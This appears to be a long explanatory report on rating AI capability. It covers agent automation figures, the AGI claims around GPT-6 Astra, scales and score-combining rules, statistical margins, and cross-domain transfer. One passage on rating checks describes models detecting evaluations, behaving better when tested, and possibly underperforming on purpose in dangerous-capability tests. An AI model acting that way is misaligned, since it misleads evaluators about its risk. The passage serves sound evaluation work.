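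The figures are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose an agent works on 100 changes of 100 lines each. It completes 12 alone, and engineers write a total of 1,000 lines in the other 88. The agent has then written 90% of the code but completed only 12% of the changes without help.

Unlike the shop and the proof, this case covers many tasks, so it shows how often people were involved, though less about what they did. Steering might be a one-line correction or an afternoon of explanation, and a company would save far more time if it were only a correction. A count of hours would be more useful to a manager than a count of changes.

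Such figures also need careful reading because agents may need a person's approval even for work they complete without help. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that engineers had to approve the AI-generated code, which made up 75% of new code across Google in April, up from 50% the previous autumn. If DeepMind has the same rule, a person also approved the 12% of changes that agents completed without help.

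DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt. One possible reason is that people cannot review code as fast as agents write it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted coding tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but output rose by less because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Review times rose by 49% and requests for revisions nearly doubled, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French article.

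Figures from other developers are hard to compare with DeepMind's. Anthropic, for instance, says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That is a share of research work, while DeepMind's 12% is a share of code changes, and people may still do a lot of the work that Claude leads.

DeepMind published its own figures in a safety report, where a low level of automation is reassuring. The 75% figure came from Google's chief executive, who has AI products to sell. Both may be accurate, but a company can choose which measure to publicise.

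### Does quick feedback explain the results?

How quickly and clearly errors show fits the agents' results better than task length does. The agents did best on the Fermat proof, which people expected to take years. They did worse on code changes, which usually take hours or days, and worst at running a shop, where many decisions take minutes.

| Case | Length for a person | How an error shows | Result |
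|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat proof | Years | Lean rejects a faulty proof soon after an agent submits it | Finished and checked |
| Code at Google DeepMind | Usually hours or days | Tests find some faults in minutes, but code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble months later | People helped with about 88% of changes |
| Andon Market | Minutes for many decisions, years for the whole job | Unsold stock builds up over weeks, and slow sales have many possible causes | $62,000 loss in four months |

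Task length does not explain why the Fermat proof succeeded and Andon Market did poorly. The proof can be seen as thousands of short tasks, and METR, whose time horizons measure task length, does not count separate problems as one long task. But running a shop also consists largely of short decisions. Mistakes are caught sooner in the proof, because Lean stops a faulty proof from entering the project. In a shop, a bad order for candles uses up money, and the agent may not learn for weeks that it was a mistake.

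The Fermat project provides a better test, because the same agents did well on the work Lean checked and worse on the rest. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files also appear word for word in another file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. After an update to Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. The agents' time estimates were also unreliable. One step they expected to take weeks took 2 hours and 16 minutes, while a lemma estimated at days turned out to depend on a theorem estimated at months. Length cannot explain this contrast within a single project, but the instructions might, since the agents' goal was a correct proof. The platform also encouraged repetition by handling each statement separately.

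Other evidence suggests that feedback is not the full explanation. Lean gave the same clear feedback during the early attempts, but these failed because the agents lost track of the work, a problem one would expect on a long task. In Project Vend, the agent could have checked each price against the cost before selling, but it still sold at a loss.

Agents can also do badly at research with a measurable goal. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. The agents could run experiments to measure their progress, but a score can show that an idea is poor without suggesting a better one. The agents' best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gains.

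OpenAI's internal results suggest that the kind of work matters too. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). If the two kinds of task were similar in length, length cannot explain the gap. Feedback does not clearly explain it either, because a programmer can usually check quickly whether inference code runs and how fast.

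On balance, feedback explains the order of the three cases better than length does, but the comparison is weak. The shop used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the first Fermat run used a research model about as strong as Claude Fable 5.1, so the stronger model may account for part of the difference. The shop also involved dealing with customers, employees and suppliers, who are less predictable than theorems.

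A hospital could test the effect of feedback timing with its fifty invented patients. In one run, the booking system would report a wrong address as soon as the agent sent a letter. In another, the agent would find out only when the patient missed the scan six weeks later. The hospital would keep the model, tools and patients the same, and repeat each run several times to help separate a real difference from luck. If delayed feedback caused many more missed scans, the hospital could add early checks, such as asking each patient to confirm the appointment within three days. If both runs went badly, faster feedback would not be enough, and the hospital should look for another cause, such as the agent's memory.

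## Turning results into a level: GPT-6 Astra as an example

In September 2026, several well-known people looked at much the same results for GPT-6 Astra and disagreed about whether it was artificial general intelligence (AGI). To turn test results into a level, an assessor has to choose a comparison group, a required success rate and a rule for combining strong results with weak ones. These choices can affect the level as much as the results do.

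### The AGI claims and the replies

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing on 3 September with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Fried, Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Huxiu reports that when a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept.

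Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". He didn't define AGI, but in March he had made a similar claim based on a very unusual definition. The podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said that it already could, and added that the company would not have to stay that valuable. Fortune (2026) notes that few researchers accept this definition, because a company can succeed without the full range of human abilities.

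Huang also had a financial interest in the claim. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and supplied the chips that trained Astra, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). This is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false.

The foundation behind the most quoted result was more careful. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls Astra meaningful progress but adds, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test covers only one part of intelligence. He predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

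Part of the disagreement has little to do with Astra, and another high benchmark score would not resolve it. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who thinks that AI became general when it mastered language, years before Astra. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models need.

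Huxiu argues that the dispute is evidence against AGI, because people would stop arguing once a system had crossed the threshold. But people who set different thresholds will disagree about any system that falls between them, however good the evidence is.

On 10 September AGI Society, a research organisation, published a table comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. These tests include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The Society found no generally accepted test for AGI, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions. For the imitation game, the table relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra can probably converse at least as well as they did, but an assessor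 should label this an inference rather than a result.

The Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Only this later work is evidence of Astra's capability, although the discovery is evidence of what OpenAI can build.

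### The Marcus-Brundage test

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. On launch day, he had answered Brockman by pointing to a list of ten tasks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but said he knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten.

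The tasks come from a bet that Marcus and Brundage made in December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, will give $20,000 to charity if AI cannot do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Using a separate system for each of the ten tasks would not count, but developers may adapt a system to a task with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

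| Task | Who could be expected to do it | Closest public evidence for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, and answer questions about its plot and characters | Ordinary adults | None in OpenAI's launch results |
| Do the same with a new novel | Ordinary adults | None in OpenAI's launch results |
| Write newspaper-quality obituaries without invented facts | Ordinary adults | None in OpenAI's launch results |
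| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adults | ARC-AGI-3, whose games are simple |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Experts | Praise from a legal software company with early access |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Experts | Scores of 53% to 74% on other kinds of coding task |
| Write a book of Pulitzer Prize quality | The most proficient people | None in OpenAI's launch results |
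| Write a screenplay of Oscar quality | The most proficient people | None in OpenAI's launch results |
| Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | The most proficient people | Better results on the gaps between prime numbers |
| Translate published proofs into a form a computer can check | The most proficient people | The formalised Navier–Stokes proof |

Astra has therefore not passed, but in most rows this is because nobody has published a suitable test. Even the last row, where the evidence is strong, requires success on all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Marcus and Brundage anticipated this problem and told the judges to decide what is feasible, and not to fail AI on a task merely because nobody had tried it.

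Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the tasks demand superintelligence. This is partly fair, since hardly anyone could write a prize-winning book. A system can miss two tasks and still pass, but it would still have to complete at least two of the four hardest. Passing would be very good evidence of general ability, but failing would be weak evidence against it, because most people would fail too.

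Forrester's definition of AGI requires three abilities: learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. Forrester rates Astra at the first of four stages, "competent", though it considers Astra's collaboration weak and notes that Astra doesn't retain what it learns in a game after the run ends. It therefore concludes that AGI has arrived, although much the same evidence left ARC Prize unconvinced.

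### Astra's results in the three tiers

The next table sorts Astra's public results by tier. Most come from OpenAI's launch announcement, and the rest from the independent tests in earlier sections. The last column lists important abilities that none of these results cover.

| Tier | Stronger results | Weaker results | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern recognition | 92.7% at finding the right item in screenshots of professional software; 0.84 out of 1 at transcribing sheet music | 82.7 at counting objects (people: 94.0); 23.8 on microscopy and pathology (people: 82.0) | Speech and other sound |
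| Reasoning | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4; 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions | 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam; two of 68 open Erdős problems | Social and ethical reasoning |
| Agency | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with reasoning preserved; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit | 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness; 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work | Work that depends on memories from weeks earlier; physical tasks |

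"Stronger" and "weaker" are only rough labels, since a low score on a very hard test can be more impressive than a high score on an easy one. For example, solving two of 68 Erdős problems is a major achievement despite the low success rate.

Astra's memory is easy to overrate because it scored 96.3% on a test of finding a particular item among several similar ones in a text of up to a million tokens. This tests whether Astra can use a long text that is in front of it, not whether it remembers a patient's address from a conversation last month. GPT-5 scored zero for this second kind of memory, called long-term memory storage.

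The launch results also lack human baselines, except in the discussion of ARC-AGI-3. The tables leave out GDPval, OpenAI's own test, which compares AI with experienced professionals on samples of paid work. Its results would have been the most relevant evidence under OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work.

### Three scales, three verdicts

Astra is at about level 3 on OpenAI's ladder. Level 2 requires solving basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate, and Astra's science and mathematics scores are well above that. Level 3 requires acting on a user's behalf for several days. Huxiu credits Astra with working alone for that long, but its scores on the practical tests range from about 41% to 73%. An assessor would therefore award level 3 if the required success rate were about half, but not if it were 95%.

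There is also some evidence for level 4, which covers systems that help people invent things. Mathematicians already knew that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 240 apart, and Astra helped lower that figure to 186. The ladder has no rule for deciding whether one such result is enough, or whether a system can be at level 4 while still unreliable at level 3.

On Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, Astra is at least level 1, "emerging", and probably level 2, "competent". Level 2 requires it to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. It would surely do so on mathematics and science questions, but a typical pathologist would easily beat it at reading slides. The rating depends on which tasks are included and what share of them counts as "most", and the scheme specifies neither. The ARC-AGI-3 comparison doesn't settle whether Astra reaches level 2, because the participants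 were members of the general public and the level 2 benchmark is skilled adults.

The OECD does not define an overall level, so the assessor has to rate each ability separately. For problem solving, Astra easily handles the mathematics and science questions at level 3 but has no results for the level's social and ethical reasoning. Astra probably reaches level 3 if a system needs to show only most aspects of a level, but if it needs to show all of them, the assessor has to leave Astra at level 2 until somebody runs the missing tests. For manipulation and robotic intelligence, Astra should have no rating rather than level 1, which would mean that somebody had tested it and found little ability.

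| Scale | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra | Choice that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ladder | Level 3, with some level 4 work | How often an agent has to succeed |
| Levels of AGI | At least level 1, probably level 2 | Which tasks count, and how many are "most" |
| OECD, problem solving | Level 3 or level 2 | Whether a system must show most aspects of a level or all of them |

The numbers in the middle column cannot be compared across scales, because level 2 on Google DeepMind's scale is in some respects harder to reach than level 3 on OpenAI's. The public evidence does not establish that Astra is AGI by OpenAI's economic definition, because nobody has compared it with people across most kinds of paid work. It may well qualify under weaker definitions, such as Forrester's.

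The newer GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on the GDPx benchmark but failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The second result is a reason to hesitate before rating GPT-6 Astra "competent", at least for research and analysis, although strictly both results are for a different model. After an update, the assessor should first repeat the tests on which the old version was close to a boundary between levels.

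### Rules for combining ratings

An assessor needs a rule to turn a profile of scores into one level. Suppose a system scores 90 out of 100 for nine abilities and 0 for the tenth, memory. The average is 81. The geometric mean is 0 because one score is 0, and the lowest score is also 0. Depending on the rule, the system could be described as 81% of the way to AGI or as having made no progress at all.

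The next table shows what happens as the system's memory improves and everything else stays the same.

| Memory score | Average | Geometric mean | Weakest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 81 | 57 | 1 |
| 10 | 82 | 72 | 10 |
| 50 | 86 | 85 | 50 |

The average is steady, since an error of 10 points in one ability's score moves it by only 1 point. It also rises with progress in any ability, which suits a developer tracking its models over several years. But strengths offset weaknesses in an average even when they can't in practice, as with a hospital's follow-up agent that reads and writes well but is useless because it forgets every patient.

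The geometric mean is a compromise, but a small change in one low score can change it a lot. In the first two rows, one extra point for memory, which could come from a single lucky answer, raises the result from 0 to 57. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* avoids zeros by replacing them with a tiny positive number, and gives GPT-5 an average of 58 (a point higher than the total in the profile given earlier) and a geometric mean of 16. The 16 depends heavily on the size of that replacement. Replacing zeros with 1% would have given about 39, and keeping them would have given 0.

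The same paper also tries the harmonic mean, which is stricter still and gives GPT-5 a score of roughly zero. Since every rule has defects, the paper proposes averaging the results of a range of rules, from the ordinary average to the harmonic mean. GPT-5 then scores 24 and GPT-4 scores 7. In support, the paper points out that 24 is close to GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, but this is weak evidence because the two percentages measure different things. Astra has since scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and nobody has shown that its abilities are balanced to the same degree.

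Setting the level by the weakest ability is right when a job needs every ability and nothing can substitute for a missing one. For general use, it discards too much information, since a system could improve enormously at nine of ten abilities without its level changing. It also tends to give too low a level, because each of the ten measurements includes some error, and the lowest score is more likely than the others to have been pulled down by chance.

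A fourth rule, which follows from one of the profiles that Burnell and colleagues describe, requires the system to be above the human median on every ability. This rule is clear and avoids adding up scores from unrelated scales. But a system at the 51st percentile in all ten abilities would pass, while one at the 99th in nine and the 49th in the tenth would fail.

Most people would fail it too. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are positively correlated, but even with a fairly strong correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only about one person in 11 would pass. Measurement error makes the rule harder to meet. A system that is truly above the median in all ten abilities, and has a 90% chance of scoring above the median on each test, would pass all ten only 35% of the time if the errors are independent.

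No rule can give Astra a proper total, because some of its abilities have no score. Leaving them out would reward developers for publishing only good results. It is better to show the uncertainty by calculating the total twice, once with the missing scores at 0 and once at 100. If seven abilities average 90 and three have no score, the overall average is between 63 and 93.

The choice of tests can matter as much as the rule. OpenAI introduced Astra as the world's most intelligent model, and it came first in most rows of the company's tables. However, the tables also include an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that combines several benchmarks. Astra scored 61.2 on that index, behind three Claude models, the best of which scored 65.7.

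For a purchase, the hospital would do better to combine two rules than to use one. It could reject any system that falls below a minimum set for each ability the job requires, then compare the rest by their average scores. Whatever the rule, the assessor should write it down before seeing the results, when nobody knows which system it will favour.

### Checks on the rating

A score is an estimate from a limited number of tasks, and another set of equally good tasks would give a somewhat different score. For a score p (as a fraction) on n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about

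1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A system that scores 60% on 100 tasks has a margin of about 10 points, so its true success rate could easily be 50% or 70%. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems and the best Claude models solved 36. The simple formula behind the 10-point margin is unreliable this close to 100%, but a better formula gives a range of about 87% to nearly 100% for Astra and 74% to 95% for the Claude models. Because these ranges overlap, a gap of four problems is weak grounds for putting the models at different levels.

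This margin covers only luck in the choice of tasks. Developers add another kind of luck when they report the best of several runs. OpenAI reports the highest score Astra reached at any reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested six effort settings with Astra's reasoning preserved, and the scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. The 99.9% came from the third-highest setting, while the highest gave 98.6%. These differences are trivial, but in the standard harness the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting. A customer who pays for a low setting should not rely on the top score.

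A level should also include a success rate, because level 3 at 50% success is a very different rating from level 3 at 95%. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. At an 88% success rate, it would finish ten such tasks in a row only about 28% of the time, assuming independent errors.

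The human baseline needs the same precision. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age what "smarter than humans" could mean if nobody says which humans, at what, and with which tools. ARC Prize answers much of this. It tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and compared the number of actions Astra took on each level with the median among the people who completed it.

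That comparison excludes people who did not complete a level, which makes the standard harder for Astra. But Astra also had an advantage because it could keep written notes or its earlier reasoning, while the participants had no notepad. Neither detail makes the result wrong, but describing it only as "better than the median person" leaves both out.

A saturated test can support only a minimum rating, such as "at least level 2", because a score of 99.9% doesn't show how far a system's ability extends beyond the test. Including a saturated test in an average also makes strong systems look more alike than they are, since it adds almost the same number of points to each. On GPQA Diamond, all six models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 92.6% and 96.0%. The test has 198 questions, so the margin of error for each model is about 3 points, nearly as large as the gap between the highest and lowest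 scores.

Saturation can also make a system look more general than it is. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test was hard for AI until Astra, so people could mistake the last unsolved test for the last missing ability. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended invention.

The last check is whether the model detects that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. The effect on a rating depends on what the test measures. In a test of good behaviour, the model may be more careful than in real use, so it looks safer than it is. In a test of dangerous abilities, it might deliberately do badly and look weaker than it is. Both errors understate the model's risk, so it could be wrongly rated below a safety threshold.

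In OpenAI's hacking test, Astra never went beyond its permitted target. This result is very reassuring if Astra treated the tasks as ordinary work, but if Astra suspected a trap, the result is much weaker evidence of how it behaves for customers. Evaluators usually check by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. That method is less dependable with Astra, which needs fewer written steps and may notice a test without writing anything about it.

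Assessors can reduce the problem by making tests look like real work. The hospital's invented patients should have ordinary names, misspelt notes and some irrelevant letters in their files, since fifty tidy records with one obvious problem each would look like an exam. The testers could then run a second version in which they tell the agent it is being tested. If the agent behaves better in that version, the hospital should base its rating on the first one and keep checking a sample of the agent's work once the agent is in use.

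## Testing whether strength in one domain carries over to another

A rating covers only the tested domains, but buyers often want to use a system in others. Most public results for GPT-6 Astra concern mathematics, science, software and puzzles, while a hospital would use it for scans, appointments and letters to patients. The hospital needs to know whether those results transfer, meaning that they also hold in domains that were not tested.

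### Three meanings of transfer

Someone who says that AI capability transfers between domains may mean any of three things:

- Models that beat other models in one domain also beat them in others.
- A single model is about equally good in every domain, compared with people.
- Training a model in one domain improves it in another.

The invented scores below show how the first claim can be true while the second is false.

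| | Software tasks | Reading scans |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 |
| Model B | 60 | 20 |
| Model C | 80 | 30 |
| Typical professional | 70 | 90 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, and each model's scan score is exactly half its software score minus 10. But Model C is better than a typical programmer and far worse than a typical radiologist. A hospital that chose C for its software score would get a bad scan reader, even though it is the best of the three.

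The table doesn't show how training in one domain affects scores in the other. If C's developer trained it on more software tasks until it scored 90, its scan score might rise, stay at 30 or fall. C may lead in both columns only because its developer spent more on both.

### Do better models do better at everything?

Researchers test whether strength in one domain carries over to another by applying factor analysis to models instead of people. They start with a table of scores, with one row for each model and one column for each test, and calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two tests rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. If all the correlations are high, one number per model, called a general factor, can reproduce most of the table. The share of variance it explains is the share of the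 differences between models' scores that it accounts for.

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors explained 82% of the variance: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). The statistical model fitted the data rather poorly, as expected with so few language models.

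In a larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) took 3,862 models from a public repository and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. Scores on the 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73 with one another, and a general factor explained 66% of the variance. In people, a general factor usually explains 40% to 50%.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the three factors in the earlier study were correlated with each other (0.22 to 0.51). The *ADELE technical blog*, from a project that rates the demands of tasks, attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that are too narrow to reveal the structure of a model's abilities. For example, none of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests measured spatial ability, so their analysis could not have found a separate spatial factor, and they acknowledge that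 this gap may have inflated their general factor.

Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, has built a single scale on the assumption that a general factor captures most of what benchmarks measure. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. The basic formula, which Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out, predicts a model's score on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

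Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. Epoch fixes the capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and that of GPT-5 at 150. If α were 0.1, GPT-5 would score 88% on a benchmark of difficulty 130 and 12% on one of difficulty 170. Results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

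The benchmarks agree with each other fairly well. In an analysis of pairs of benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 within a category. (These are correlations between rankings, so they ignore the size of the gaps between models.)

However, much of this agreement may come from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 6 to 16, reading and arithmetic scores would be strongly correlated because older children are better at both, but the correlation would be weaker within a single school year. Similarly, a model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason. A buyer usually chooses between models released within a few months of each other, and for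 those the published correlations are probably too high.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a general factor explained about half the variance in benchmark scores. A second, much weaker component separated models that were good at agentic tasks from models that were good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the agentic end were all Claude models and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness". It was only borderline significant, but it matched Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

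The pattern has partly lasted. Epoch now calculates separate indices for mathematics and software. A model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected for a model with a general index of 160. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* reported that Claude models were still stronger in software than their general index predicted. The gap in mathematics had almost closed, and the mathematics indices of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general indices.

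These indices describe each model only relative to other models. If every model were terrible at reading scans, a scan-reading index would still give the best of them a high number. The indices also can't show which domain is improving fastest, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace. A general index is therefore useful for making a shortlist. A hospital that knows nothing else should try the highest-ranked models first, then find out whether any of them is good enough.

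### Is one model equally good in every domain?

Time horizons allow comparison with people because they measure tasks by how long people need to complete them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons for nine benchmarks, using published scores instead of new experiments.

| Domain | 50% horizon of the best models in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
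| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating computers and websites | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

If the software horizon was about 100 minutes, the computer-use horizon was between 1 and 2.5 minutes. A model that could complete a programming task that takes a person an hour and a half could not reliably fill in a form that takes a person five minutes. METR describes computer use as about two years behind, which follows from the growth rates. Closing a 50-fold gap takes between five and six doublings, or nearly two years at four months per doubling, though the software horizon will also have grown by then.

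The ratio is rough because some benchmarks publish only an overall score. For those, METR could not measure how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, so it assumed the average rate from its own software tasks. This makes the computer-use figures especially uncertain.

METR could not fully explain the gap either. The original OSWorld paper found that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures it examined. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying code, so poor clicking cannot be the whole explanation.

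*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a paper from November, still gives the figure of 40 to 100 in the present tense, although the figure describes models that are now more than a year and a half old. Newer evidence comes from OSWorld 2.0, the benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% with partial credit. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. It reports that an agent needs more than 250 steps for an average task, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version.

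Computer use has improved a great deal, but nobody can convert a score with partial credit into a time horizon. The computer-use horizon was 1 to 2.5 minutes in March 2025. If it kept doubling every four months, it would have reached roughly 25 to 55 minutes by September 2026. Astra's score is plausible for a model in that range or somewhat above it. The software horizon had grown to about a working week by then, so the ratio between the two could still be around 40 or more, even though agents can now do far longer tasks in both domains. An assessor should treat this estimate as a guess and should not quote the 2025 ratio as a current measurement.

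In some domains a time horizon means very little, because longer tasks are hardly any harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this trend, METR calculated that the success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. This doesn't mean that the model could do 16 hours of a video editor's work, because a question about one scene doesn't get more complicated when the film is longer. Before quoting a horizon for a new domain, an assessor should check that success falls as tasks get longer.

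The nine benchmarks also omit most of the work done in the economy. METR points out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks barely test the main skills of either. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an agent's horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to its horizon on nursing tasks.

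### The consultants and the jagged frontier

The domains in METR's comparison look different from one another, but AI can also help with one business task and do harm on another that seems similar to the people doing it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) showed this experimentally in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly assigned 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at their level, to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

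Some consultants had to invent a product and plan its launch, a job divided into 18 tasks. Others had to solve a business case by combining figures in a spreadsheet with notes from interviews. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong.

| | Product launch | Business case |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of GPT-4 | 12.2% more tasks completed, 25.1% faster, about 40% higher quality | Correct answers fell by 19 percentage points |
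| Detail | Both AI groups benefited | 84.5% correct without AI; 60.0% and 70.6% in the two AI groups |

Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between such tasks a "jagged technological frontier" because two tasks that are equally difficult for a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The fall in correct answers is the more important result for an assessor. Consultants with GPT-4 could have matched the control group by ignoring it, but many evidently could not tell that its answer was wrong.

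The experiment included only one task outside the frontier, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 would fail at it, so it shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are. The consultants also used GPT-4 as it was in 2023, which is now a very old model, although the paper appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026).

Later studies have found the same unevenness within narrower fields. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, asked 30 versions of 19 models to produce as many different ideas as possible in answer to scientific questions. Models that did well on a general test of creativity tended to do well on the scientific one (correlation 0.76). But Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong in condensed matter physics and weaker in nanoscience, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience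 and weaker in fundamental physics. Better models also varied more from question to question. The study is weaker evidence of scientific talent than of unevenness, because another AI model judged the ideas and the score counts ideas without measuring whether they would work.

A model sometimes does much better on one presentation of a problem than on another. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapted a test in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 when it saw only a picture of the boxes, and 0.989 when it also received a text description of them. The format made no significant difference for the 11 people who took the test.

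In a puzzle test from the same study, people solved 81% of the pattern puzzles made of pictures but only about 44% of those made of letters and numbers, while the best models did better with letters and numbers than with pictures. The human figures come from different groups and slightly different puzzles, and only nine people took each text version. Still, a hospital should test an agent on referral letters in the scanned form it will receive, because typed letters could make it look much more capable.

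### Does training in one domain improve another?

AI systems have differed in whether strength in one domain carries over to others. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Language models, by contrast, learned to predict ordinary web text and then overtook specialised programs at many language tasks without being trained for each one individually.

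For reasoning, the most informative experiments have used mathematics, because many of its problems have checkable answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) first compared more than 20 publicly available models that developers had trained further to reason. Most of the models that improved in mathematics improved little in other areas, such as answering everyday questions and following instructions. This comparison could not isolate the cause, since the models differed in many ways.

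They therefore ran a controlled experiment. They took one model, Qwen3-14B, and trained copies of it only on mathematics, using two methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the copy learns to imitate worked solutions that another model has written.
- In reinforcement learning, the copy writes its own solutions, and the training procedure rewards those that reach the right answer.

The copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other domains, while those trained by imitation often lost some of their general ability. Huan and colleagues compared the copies with the original model and found that imitation had changed the internal representations and the choice of words much more than reinforcement learning had. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens solutions the model could already produce, while imitation pulls it toward another model's habits, even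 in areas where its own habits worked better.

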